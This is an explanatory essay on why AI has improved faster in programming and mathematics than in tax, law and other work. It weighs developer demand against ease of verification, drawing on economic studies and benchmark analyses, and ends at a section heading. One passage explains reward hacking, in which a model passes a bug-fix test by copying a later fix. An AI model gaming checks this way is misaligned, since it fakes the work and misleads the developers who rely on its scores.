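# Commercial Demand and Developer Priorities as Causes of Uneven AI Progress

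## Uneven AI progress and how models are trained

Artificial intelligence has improved at different speeds in different fields of work. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, became very good at programming and mathematics before they became comparably good at tax, law, office administration and most other work that people do at a computer. Researchers call this profile of abilities "jagged". One of the two main explanations is that AI companies put their data, training tasks, computing power and skilled staff into fields where customers would pay, where their own engineers would use the results, or where progress would speed up AI research. The other is that programming and mathematics are easier to train on, whatever a company spends, because a computer can check the answers. Forecasts depend on which explanation is right, because companies can change the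 pattern if it results from their priorities, but extra spending will change it only slowly if it results from differences between the fields.

### The pattern in 2026

The clearest results are in mathematics. OpenAI's September 2026 model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, according to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. It scored 74.1% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work.

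Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, wrote in February 2026 that coding agents (models that write, run and correct code over many steps) "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Tax work is a long way behind. Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, tests models on 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files between them, and an attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the grading criteria. On the leaderboard in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which includes models from autumn 2026, the best model passes 10.8% of its attempts. The top score on the company's research mathematics test is 83.2%, but the two tests were not set to a common difficulty, so the gap between the scores does not measure how far tax lags. Models do much better on Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, where the top score is 77.64% on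 the kind of research questions a corporate tax department handles. Answering a tax question is evidently much easier for current models than working through a client's records and delivering something a firm could use.

The slower fields are improving too. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in architecture, video, data analysis and other areas, and human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. By July 2026 the best agent matched or beat the professional on 16.1% of projects, up from 2.5% less than eight months earlier, The Decoder reports in *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more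 than 6,000 text-based work tasks, and found mostly broad, continuous improvement with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. The question is therefore why two fields are ahead of others that are also improving.

### How a language model gets its abilities

Developers build a model in stages, and they can favour a field at every stage. In pretraining, they train the model to predict the next word or word fragment throughout a vast body of text. After each error, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, calls pretraining a type of imitation learning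 because it pushes the model towards recreating patterns in what people have already written.

The choice of text matters even in pretraining. In an April 2026 talk, transcribed in Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), Karpathy recalled that chess ability rose sharply between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He attributed the rise to someone at OpenAI adding a huge amount of chess data to the pretraining text, though many people took it for general progress. He was repeating something he had read online, so the anecdote is only moderately strong evidence. Few customers pay a chatbot to play chess, so if the story is right, a developer's decision produced the improvement without much commercial demand behind it.

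After pretraining, developers often use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, often written by paid professionals. For example, a company that wants its model to write better radiology reports can buy good reports to train it on. Fine-tuning requires good answers but no automatic way to tell them from bad ones, so it is useful in fields where grading is hard. Its weakness is that the model is still imitating, so training on competent human work tends to bring the model towards that level.

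In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks without example answers, its attempts are scored, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In an older form, RL from human feedback, the score reflects which answers people prefer. The newer form, RL with verifiable rewards, uses scores that a program can compute, such as whether a sum is right. OpenAI's o1, introduced in September 2024 and trained on mathematics and coding problems, started the current wave of RL training. Bengio and colleagues observe that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining and from extra computing power at the time of use. The choice of training tasks therefore has more influence than it once did on where a model excels.

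### A programming task, step by step

An RL environment is a simulated workplace where a model practises tasks and a grader scores its work. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment start-ups for the research organisation Epoch AI. They describe several environments, including copies of a spreadsheet program and of a holiday rental website.

An engineer takes a snapshot of a repository, the collection of files that makes up a program, at a moment when it contains a known bug. Some of the program's automatic tests fail because of that bug. The environment supplies an operating system and tools for reading, editing and running the code, and the model receives a prompt to fix the bug. The model opens files, changes some lines, perhaps runs the program, and stops. The grader then runs the tests. The attempt scores 1 if the tests that failed before now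 pass and those that passed before still pass, and 0 otherwise. The training software runs many attempts at the same task, then shifts the model's weights towards whatever the successful attempts had in common.

Nobody has to read the code, so, as Toner stresses, computing power is the main limit on how much the model can practise. But a model can also pass by looking up a later version of the repository and copying the fix. This is one form of what developers call reward hacking, or getting the score without doing the work. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as their top quality requirement, and one said that it takes "many many iterations" of checking. Tests also miss much of what engineers value, since several solutions may pass when only one is well designed.

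### Why uniform results teach nothing

A task is useful for RL only if some attempts score higher than others. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, compares attempts at the same task. Suppose the model makes 64 attempts, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and 2 pass. The average score is 2/64, or about 0.03. The two successes are about 0.97 above the average and the 62 failures about 0.03 below it, so the update makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the two successes. If all 64 fail or all 64 pass, every score equals the average, and the comparison doesn't favour any attempt. When a share *p* of attempts pass, the variance of the scores is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when all fail or all pass and largest when half pass.

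Developers therefore want tasks near the edge of what a model can do. Barber and Denain report that several interviewees asked for a minimum pass rate of 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and that a developer might discard a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. In fields where a model fails at every task, developers must first find easier tasks or fine-tune on worked examples, both of which take expert time. In fields where it does well, the existing tasks become too easy and someone has to write harder ones.

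### A legal memo

A legal memo has no test suite to check it, so developers grade this kind of work with a rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or a model uses to judge an answer with no single correct form. The corporate law tasks in APEX-Agents, a test of professional work, are typical. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* reports that professionals write the prompt and the rubric for these tasks, and that the environment contains many files and applications irrelevant to the task.

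Suppose the task is to advise a client who wants to end a supply contract because the supplier has a new owner. A lawyer might write a rubric with one point each for finding the clause on changes of ownership, noticing that a later amendment shortened the notice period, giving the right deadline, and warning about the penalty for early exit. The model searches the files and writes its memo. A second language model grades the memo against the rubric and awards three of the four points, so the attempt scores 0.75. The first model is then updated much as it was for the bug fix. Real rubrics can be far longer. Vals AI's rubrics for tax questions contain between 3 and 89 checks.

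The scoring rule also affects how much a model can learn. According to Accounting Today's *'AI can't do accounting' benchmarks are asking the wrong question*, the legal AI company Harvey has a benchmark that passes an attempt only if it satisfies every item on the rubric. That standard is sensible for work a client will rely on, but it could be useless as a training signal, because the 0.75 memo would score zero along with all the worse ones and the model would have nothing to learn from. Partial credit restores the differences between attempts, but it also rewards a memo that gets three points right and misses the deadline.

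A company can pay lawyers to write prompts and rubrics (Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task, in any field, at $200 to $2,000), pay reviewers to catch bad ones, and buy computing power for more attempts. It can't easily buy a grader that is right. Toner gives legal analysis as an example of work where a model's verdict may not match expert judgement. Lawyers could grade every attempt, but then their hours would limit the number of attempts, and 64 memos per task would use those hours up fast. A rubric covers only what its author thought of, so a memo earns nothing for a sound argument that the author missed. Whether the advice was good may not become clear until a dispute years later.

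Law therefore has lower *trainability* than programming, meaning that the same increase in effort (data, training tasks, computing power and skilled staff) improves a model less in law. The size of the difference has to be measured because it can't be derived from how models are trained.

### Two explanations

According to the demand explanation, the training method would have worked on plenty of other things, but programming came first because companies wanted it and built the environments for it first. The commentator Daniel Miessler (2026), in *Coding is a Meta-Task*, thinks that AI labs optimise for coding probably because "it makes money", though he adds that skill at code carries over to other kinds of problem. Fast Company Middle East wrote in June 2026 that coding tools bring in revenue now and also advance the labs' longer-term bet on AI that improves itself.

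The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gave the rival explanation its best-known form in July 2025. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to verify. Other tasks run the opposite way: anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, and finding out whether it benefits people takes years. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

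- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the check tracks real quality closely;
- solutions can be ranked by how good they are, beyond right or wrong.

A bug fix with good tests does well on most of these, and the legal memo does poorly on the first and the fourth.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have so far solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei acknowledges, a benchmark that is hard to verify is unlikely to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks on which the law could have failed. "Proportional" is also a figure of speech, since nobody has defined units for either quantity. And the law does not predict which of the many verifiable tasks AI will solve first, so demand could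 still have a large influence on the order.

In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Karpathy argued that a model can practise a task if the environment is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automatic process can score them). He compared this with 1980s computing, when the best predictor of whether a machine would take over a job was whether someone could write down the job's rules. On tasks that are not verifiable in this way, models would have to improve through generalisation from other training or through imitation.

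By April 2026 he gave somewhat more weight to demand. In the talk for Sequoia Capital he attributed jaggedness to a combination of "verifiable" and "labs care", and said labs had probably left out many verifiable environments because the resulting skill would not be useful enough. Toner also gives weight to both factors. She mentions that coding is lucrative and that AI companies have abundant expertise in it, but says they train heavily on mathematics and code primarily because they can grade solutions at scale.

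### Why the explanations are hard to separate

Customers pay for programming, AI companies employ thousands of people who do it, and software engineers were writing automatic tests for their own purposes long before language models existed. The explanation based on demand and the one based on automatic checking both predict early progress in programming, so that progress doesn't favour either explanation.

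The causes also reinforce each other. A company with a fixed budget gets more visible progress from a field where work is easy to grade, so verifiability attracts effort. Effort can also make a field more verifiable. Wei points out that preparing an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and that preparing a good set of test cases does much the same for a program. Companies pay for such keys and tests where they expect a return. One founder told Barber and Denain that "labs index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and gave office workflows as an example of work that is both. Karpathy went further in the talk and said that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, even writing, with a panel of language models as judges.

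A summary of the talk that MarketNews reposted gives a rough formula for this, in which a spike in capability is the product of verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value. If the formula is taken literally, there is no unique way to divide credit for a spike among the four factors, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. One can still ask what happens when one factor changes and the others stay fixed, and fields that are high on one factor and low on another are useful for this. Toner mentions poems that must satisfy formal constraints. A program can check the constraints quite easily, but AI developers have mostly ignored such poems because so few people need them. Tax work is closer to the opposite case, since it has plenty of paying clients but the finished product takes an expert to grade.

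## Turning the demand explanation into a testable claim

Constrained poems and tax work suggest that ease of checking and demand both matter, but they can't show how much. Finding out requires a version of the demand explanation that could turn out to be false. Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1960s, studying railways, medicines and factory equipment. *Demand-pull* is their term for the idea that inventors work on whatever the market will reward, and *technology-push* is their term for the idea that breakthroughs make new products possible, which firms then develop and sell. There is still little work of this kind on AI. For example, *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) models which workers will adopt an AI tool, but it takes the tool's strengths as given and mentions only briefly that they may respond to training data and market incentives.

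### Motives and channels

The loosest form of the explanation is that programming improved because AI companies cared about it. Nobody could refute this, because any improvement can be taken as evidence that somebody cared. In *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) made this complaint about a group of influential studies which had concluded that demand governs innovation. Most of the studies defined demand so broadly that it included influences other than demand. Mowery and Rosenberg also objected that researchers had selected cases by their outcome. Nearly every successful innovation has a customer, so studying only successes leaves out the innovations that customers wanted just as much but didn't get. Mowery and Rosenberg still thought demand was necessary for innovation, but they objected to treating it as sufficient.

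The three possible motives are revenue, the engineers' own daily use of the product (dogfooding) and the automation of AI research. Only revenue is commercial demand in the strict sense. All three motives favour programming, but they would lead to different results elsewhere. If revenue matters most, companies should work on tax as soon as clients will pay for it. If the engineers' own use matters most, models should improve fastest in the languages and tools that AI companies use, and more slowly in the decades-old COBOL programs that banks run, even if banks pay well. If automating research matters most, companies would keep training their models to run machine-learning experiments even with no outside customers.

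A motive can improve a model only through the effort it leads to. If a company announces a push into law but buys no legal data, builds no legal environments, assigns no extra computing power and hires nobody, its effort in law hasn't changed. These four kinds of effort don't always increase together. A company might buy thousands of legal tasks but give its model little computing time to practise on them. Treating effort as a single quantity is therefore a useful simplification.

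The demand explanation now consists of two claims, either of which could be wrong. The first is that companies raised their effort faster in programming than in other fields because of one or more of these motives. The second is that the gap in progress would have been much smaller without that faster increase.

### A simple model

Progress in a field over some period can be written as

progress = trainability × growth in the logarithm of effort + spillover

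The logarithm is there because effort usually has diminishing returns. The first thousand practice tasks improve a model more than the tenth thousand do. In base 2, growth in effort is the number of times effort doubled, and trainability is the number of points of progress per doubling. Spillover is improvement that came from effort elsewhere, such as better general training or practice on code that also helps with spreadsheets.

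In an invented example with two fields and no spillover, the first field has a trainability of 1, meaning it gains 1 point each time the company doubles its effort. The company doubles its effort there three times, to eight times the original level. The second field has a trainability of 2, and effort there doubles one and a half times, to about 2.8 times the original level. Both fields gain 3 points, so someone who saw only the scores couldn't tell that another doubling would add 1 point to the first field and 2 points to the second.

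Trainability can change over time because a company can pay for better ways to grade the work. The model therefore has to cover a stated period and count spending on graders as effort.

### Companies spend more where spending works

When companies choose fields sensibly, we get the wrong answer if we test the demand explanation by checking whether the fields that received more effort made more progress.

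Suppose field A has a trainability of 2, meaning that it gains 2 points each time effort doubles, and field B has a trainability of 1. If effort doubles twice in A and once in B, A gains 4 points and B gains 1. On a graph of progress against effort, a line through the two fields has a slope of 3 points per doubling, which is more than a doubling adds in either field. The line is too steep because its slope also reflects A's greater trainability.

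More data of the same kind would make this worse. For example, a new field with a trainability of 3 and three doublings would gain 9 points. The line from A to that field would have a slope of 5 points per doubling, even though no field gains more than 3.

Anyone who says that priorities caused most of the gap has to say whether they are imagining more effort in law or less in programming, because the two give different answers. In the same example, A leads B by 3 points. If the company had given B two doublings as well, B would have gained 2 points and the lead would be 2. If it had held A to one doubling instead, A would have gained 2 points and the lead would be 1. Equalizing effort therefore removes one third of the gap in the first case and two thirds in the second.

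There is good evidence that companies behave this way. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, examined patents from 443 large US corporations and compared 241 industries. Sales, his measure of demand in this test, explained 24% of the variation in patents between industries. Before running any analysis, he had sorted the industries into seven groups by how rich their technical knowledge seemed. When he let the number of patents per dollar of sales differ between groups, the share explained rose to 81%. An extra million dollars of sales went with roughly eight times as many patents in electronics as in the mainly mechanical industries he used as a baseline. Scherer got very similar results when he replaced patents with research spending, so companies were also spending more where the opportunities were better.

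A good test has to allow for unequal trainability, not assume that trainability is the same everywhere. According to Rosenberg's *Science, Invention and Economic Growth* (1974), Jacob Schmookler, whose patent studies had made demand-pull influential, came close to that assumption by treating inventions as available at the same price in every industry. Rosenberg replied that inventions are not equally possible in all industries, and Scherer's results support him. There are at least four ways to allow for unequal trainability.

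### Order in time

If demand caused the progress, demand should have risen first, then effort, then results. Schmookler (1962) applied this reasoning to American railways in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*. He compared railway investment, share prices and patents over roughly a century and found that they rose and fell together in long swings. Patents generally peaked or bottomed out one to three years after investment did. In the biggest boom, share prices peaked in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912.

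Schmookler considered whether each wave of inventions had caused the next wave of investment, and gave two reasons to doubt it. If it had, investment would have reached its all-time high in the 1920s, one wave after patents did, but both peaked around 1910. Each wave of patents was also usually closer in length to the investment wave of the same period than to the next one. He was cautious about the lag between patents and investment, because the Patent Office took up to a year or two to grant a patent and his investment figures recorded installations rather than decisions. He therefore concluded only that invention and investment had moved together.

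Hötte (2023), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, found no support for demand-pull as a driver of growth or innovation in 307 US manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012. She used patents to measure innovation and output to measure the market. Industries grew faster and patented more when the industries whose patents they built on had been inventive, a form of spillover. Patents are a poor measure of how technology spreads, as Hötte acknowledges, and the causes of innovation differ between industries. Her results are a reason to doubt that demand-pull is a general law, but they don't show whether it operated in a particular industry such as AI.

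She also found that innovation builds on itself, with increasing returns. A field of AI could therefore keep its lead long after the original reason for favouring it had gone.

A test based on timing assumes that researchers can date each step and that companies don't act on demand before it appears. The second assumption is hard to defend. Scherer found that patents were most closely related to investment at about the time of the invention, and suggested that corporate inventors might anticipate demand. If an AI company trains a model on legal work this year for customers it expects next year, the dates alone will make it seem that demand didn't influence the training. Researchers would need evidence of what the company expected, such as budgets or sales forecasts.

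### Companies with different priorities

Trainability in a given field is about the same for any two companies. Suppose Company A doubles its effort in law three times and its model gains 5 points, while Company B doubles its effort once and its model gains 3. Company A's two extra doublings came with 2 extra points, so trainability in law is 1 point per doubling. After subtracting the effect of legal effort, each model has 2 points left, which are spillover.

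This calculation assumes that legal effort is the only difference between the companies that affects legal performance. But one company may also have a better general model. Researchers can partly correct for this by subtracting the difference in the two models' performance in a field where both companies made the same effort.

Companies choose to work on what they are good at, which is harder to correct for. A company with an unusually reliable way to grade legal memos has a reason to invest in law and will get more from each doubling, so the original problem returns at the level of companies. Imitation causes the opposite error. If a second company trains on legal answers from the first company's model, it gets some of the benefit without the effort, and comparing the two companies makes effort look less useful than it was.

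### Outside shocks

In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Linn used the ageing of the American population to identify changes in drug markets that neither drug companies nor scientists had caused. As the baby boomers moved from youth into middle age between 1970 and 2000, the potential market shrank for drugs that young people use and grew for drugs that middle-aged people use.

Acemoglu and Linn divided drugs into 33 categories and used surveys from 1996 to 1998 to estimate the share of its income that each age group spends on each category. To estimate the size of each category's market, they multiplied these shares by each age group's total income in every five-year period and added up the results. Because the shares stay fixed, a successful new drug cannot enlarge the measured market for its category by winning customers. They also compared each category with its own record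 over time, which removes any permanent difference in scientific difficulty, the counterpart of unequal trainability in AI.

When the potential market for a drug category grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs rose by about 4%. Actual drug use also rose by about 4% for each 1% increase in the potential market, so new drugs grew roughly in proportion to the market that companies actually faced. The estimate concerns how research is divided between categories, which is the relevant question for uneven AI progress. Acemoglu and Linn warn that the effect of the total market on total research could be quite different.

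The design assumes that ageing changed demand without changing the science. If biotechnology happened to advance fastest in drugs for middle-aged people, the method would wrongly attribute those advances to demand. The estimate hardly changed when Acemoglu and Linn dropped the categories where biotechnology firms had been most active or, separately, controlled for federal research funding. In a stricter check, they allowed each broad class of drugs its own steady trend, and their main method gave an estimate of similar size that was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They also found no significant relationship between the size of the US market and pharmaceutical patents, which they called a puzzle.

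The size of the effect is also in dispute, though its direction is fairly secure in the drug industry. Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, estimated that a 10% larger market leads to only 2.5% more new drugs. To avoid counting sales that good drugs had created, they used changes in market size predicted from countries' GDP and worldwide deaths from the relevant diseases. If the market doubled, the number of new drugs would rise by about 19% by their estimate and roughly double by Acemoglu and Linn's.

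For AI, a useful shock would change a company's reasons for working on a field without making the field easier to train on. If a government began requiring tax returns in a format that software can check, AI companies might see a new market, but they would also get a new automatic grader. Nobody could then tell which had produced the progress. Lifting a ban on selling automated tax advice would be a better test.

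### Fields with equal spending

When effort has grown by the same factor in two fields, it cannot explain why one improved more. If effort doubled twice in both, and one gained 4 points while the other gained 2, the difference must come from trainability or spillover. Researchers have to match proportional growth rather than added dollars, because an extra $10 million is about three and a half doublings for a field that had $1 million but adds only 1% to a budget of $1 billion. The test also assumes that spillover was similar and that a point of progress means the same thing in both fields.

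The economist Richard Nelson studied a version of this question for decades. In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), he asked why a country that could land people on the moon could not solve the problems of its poorest city districts. *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011) contrasted great advances against disease with little progress in how to educate children.

Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, accepted that money partly explains uneven progress. Drug companies neglect some tropical diseases because the patients are poor. But he pointed out that many needs remain unmet even though meeting them would be very profitable. Researchers had found cures for Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer, for example, but not for breast or prostate cancer.

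Nelson thought the main difference was how well people could experiment. Progress is fast where they can try a change under controlled conditions, get a clear result and repeat it elsewhere. Sailors could use lime juice against scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins, because lime juice is a well-defined substance and the instruction to drink it is hard to get wrong. A teaching method that works in one classroom may depend on the teacher, the other pupils and what happens at home, and its lasting effects may take years to appear. His account is close to the verifiability explanation, and an RL environment allows experiments of this kind. However, Nelson did not match his fields on spending, and he called the essay a very preliminary exploration. His cases make unequal trainability plausible but do not measure it.

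He also argued that spending heavily to improve practice is a poor bet where understanding is weak, and that building the understanding can take a long time. An AI company in that position might gain more from research into how to grade the work than from thousands of extra training tasks, but it would have to wait for the benefit. A comparison over one or two years could therefore show low trainability in a field where the same money would have produced results over ten.

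## Measuring which abilities advanced fastest, and at which company

To compare progress across fields, researchers need a unit that means the same thing in each. Percentage scores don't provide one because they depend on how hard the test's writers chose to make it. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do without human help, uses the length of the tasks a model can finish. Epoch AI places models and tests on a single statistical scale.

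### Task length as a unit of progress

METR measures models by their time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a professional an hour. METR first applied the measure to software and research tasks, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, extends the measure to other fields.

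METR didn't run new experiments for this. It took public scores from nine existing benchmarks and assumed that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β is how strongly task length affects success. On METR's own software tasks, β is about 0.6, so the odds of failure rise by a factor of 1.8 each time the task doubles in length. A model with a one-hour horizon would pass 50% of one-hour tasks, about 35% of two-hour tasks and about 23% of four-hour tasks.

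Some benchmarks have separate published scores for easy, medium and hard tasks, and METR can estimate both *h* and β from those. Others have only a published overall percentage, so METR assumes that β is 0.6 and finds the horizon that would produce that percentage. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people 10 minutes, the other half take 40 minutes, and a model scores 50% overall. A horizon of 20 minutes fits, because it implies about 65% on the short tasks and 35% on the long ones.

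In mathematics contests, science questions and several kinds of programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. In computer use, where a model clicks through websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. For Tesla's self-driving software, METR counted an hour of driving without a human taking over as success on an hour-long task, and found that the horizon doubled about every 20 months.

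A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind mathematics and programming, which matches METR's estimate. If the growth rates are right, most of that gap exists because mathematics and programming started improving rapidly earlier. Explaining the gap would then require explaining that earlier start, and what companies did before 2025 would matter more than what they have spent since.

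Part of the delay may have come from inaccurate clicking rather than poor reasoning. OSWorld, which introduced one of the computer-use tests, examined 550 failures and found that more than 75% involved clicking in the wrong place, often after the model had made a sensible plan. Models have since improved at computer use, and OpenAI reported a new best result with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

METR describes the result for any single benchmark as fairly noisy. Many benchmarks had no record of how long people take to complete the tasks. For one set of mathematics problems, a METR researcher timed himself on 28 questions, and for competitive programming he used rough times from his own preparation for job interviews. OSWorld had only overall scores, so METR had to assume its β. Many of the horizons are also extrapolations outside the range of task lengths in the benchmark.

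In some fields, task length doesn't work at all as a measure of difficulty. Models did nearly as well on questions about long videos as on questions about short ones, so METR left video out of its main comparison. Price was no better a measure in a test of freelance programming jobs, where the success of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relationship to what the client had paid. The broad finding that fields differ greatly in level but improve at similar rates is more secure than any particular doubling time.

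### An index of general ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from a large table of results, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150.

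The slope matters because equal gains in capability can produce very unequal gains in score. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks in the index, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a shallow slope and ARC-AGI has a steep one. A model that improves from 140 to 150 points should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Someone comparing raw scores would think the model had improved more than twice as much at the kind of task in ARC-AGI.

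Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper behind the method, though Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as Epoch's independent product.

Epoch AI also has versions of its general index for mathematics and software engineering. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only its scores in one field. A model with 160 points in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with 160 points overall.

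Epoch warns against comparing how fast the mathematics and software versions of the index rise over time, because both are built to rise at the same pace as the general index. If models improved faster at mathematics than at everything else year after year, the comparison would not show the extra speed, although it could still show a sudden one-off jump. The field versions can show whether one company's models are unusually good or bad at a field compared with other models of the same general level.

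### Claude as a test case

Training a model in a given field is about equally hard for every company, so that difficulty can't explain why one of two models with equal general ability is much better at software. Such a difference suggests that the better model's developer put more effort into software, unless special expertise or imitation of a rival caused it.

Epoch AI found such a difference almost by accident in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Epoch applied principal component analysis to the scores behind the index. This technique finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the weighted sum that accounts for the most of the remaining variation. Epoch used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores.

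The first component accounted for about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30 on the benchmarks that mattered most, so it amounts to being good at everything. The second component had both positive and negative weights. These were the largest:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated company | 0.42 |
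| OSUniverse | Operate desktop programs | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate desktop programs | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Reason about pictures of physical scenes | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if, compared with its general level, it is good at acting on a computer over many steps and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which is how the component got its name.

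The evidence is weaker than the name suggests. The component was only slightly larger than one would expect from random data of the same shape. Epoch filled in many missing scores using the five most similar models, which could make models from the same company look more alike than they are. None of the tests with large weights is an ordinary programming test, so the analysis is more direct evidence that Anthropic favoured agents than that it favoured coding.

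Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing each Claude model's field scores with its general score. Most generations of Claude, including the recent ones, did better on software than their general scores predicted and worse on mathematics. The gap in mathematics seemed to be closing, and it was less than one point for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

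Ease of checking alone is a poor explanation for why Claude does better at coding than at mathematics, since answers in mathematics are at least as easy to check as computer programs. The obvious explanation is Anthropic's focus on coding, and Epoch thinks the company probably made Claude this way on purpose.

The general index includes software tests, however, so a model that is exceptional at software gets a higher general score, and its mathematics then looks weak by comparison even if nobody neglected it. Comparing two models at the same general level has the same problem, since a model that is ahead in one field has to be behind in another. The pattern shows what Anthropic's models were relatively good at, but it doesn't show that they would have been better at mathematics if the company had cared less about code.

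### What later models did to the pattern

Claude's relative weakness in mathematics was clear at the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro were within a point of each other on the general index, but Epoch AI lists Opus 4.5 at 5% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and GPT-5 Pro at 20%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was also within a point of Opus 4.5 on the index. Opus 4.5 led Gemini 3 Pro by 77% to 73% on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, but trailed it by 86% to 91% on problems modelled on a high-school mathematics contest.

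By the following spring, Claude's mathematics was no longer weak compared with Google's. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* puts Opus 4.7 one point above Gemini 3.1 Pro on the general index, and Opus 4.7 scored 32% on the hardest FrontierMath tier against Gemini's 27%. Opus 4.7 still led by a wide margin in software, with 31% to Gemini's 9% on the MirrorCode test. Opus 4.8 came out six weeks after Opus 4.7 and scored 56% in mathematics and 66% on MirrorCode.

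In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which took first place on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives its score on the hardest tier as 88%, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 75%. Both scores come from a version of the benchmark that was corrected because an audit had found errors in 42% of the original problems.

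Fable 5 also kept Claude's lead in software. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that the model passed 65.5% of tasks on Mercor's own software test, compared with 40.8% for GPT-5.5, each with a margin of error of about six points. Fable 5 was also almost four points ahead of GPT-5.5 on the general index, so part of its lead in both fields came from its being a better model overall. FrontierMath can no longer show whether Anthropic has fallen behind again in math, because the best score on the hardest tier is now 100%.

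Anthropic's models therefore went from 5% to 88% on these problems in under seven months. If the company had decided to put more effort into mathematics, this is a striking example of a priority changing a result. But mathematics might also have improved through spillover, with no change in priorities. Benchmark scores would look the same in either case, so distinguishing the two would require evidence about what Anthropic trained on.

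The size of the company effect is also uncertain. The frontier advances by 14 points a year, so the one-point gap in mathematics that remained for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 equals less than a month of progress, whereas METR found a gap of about two years between mathematics and computer use. However, all the leading companies have worked hard on both programming and mathematics, so comparing them shows only the effect of leaning a little further towards software. Showing how much priorities matter would require a comparison with a leading company that ignored programming, and nobody has been able to observe one.

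### Does general ability explain most of the variation?

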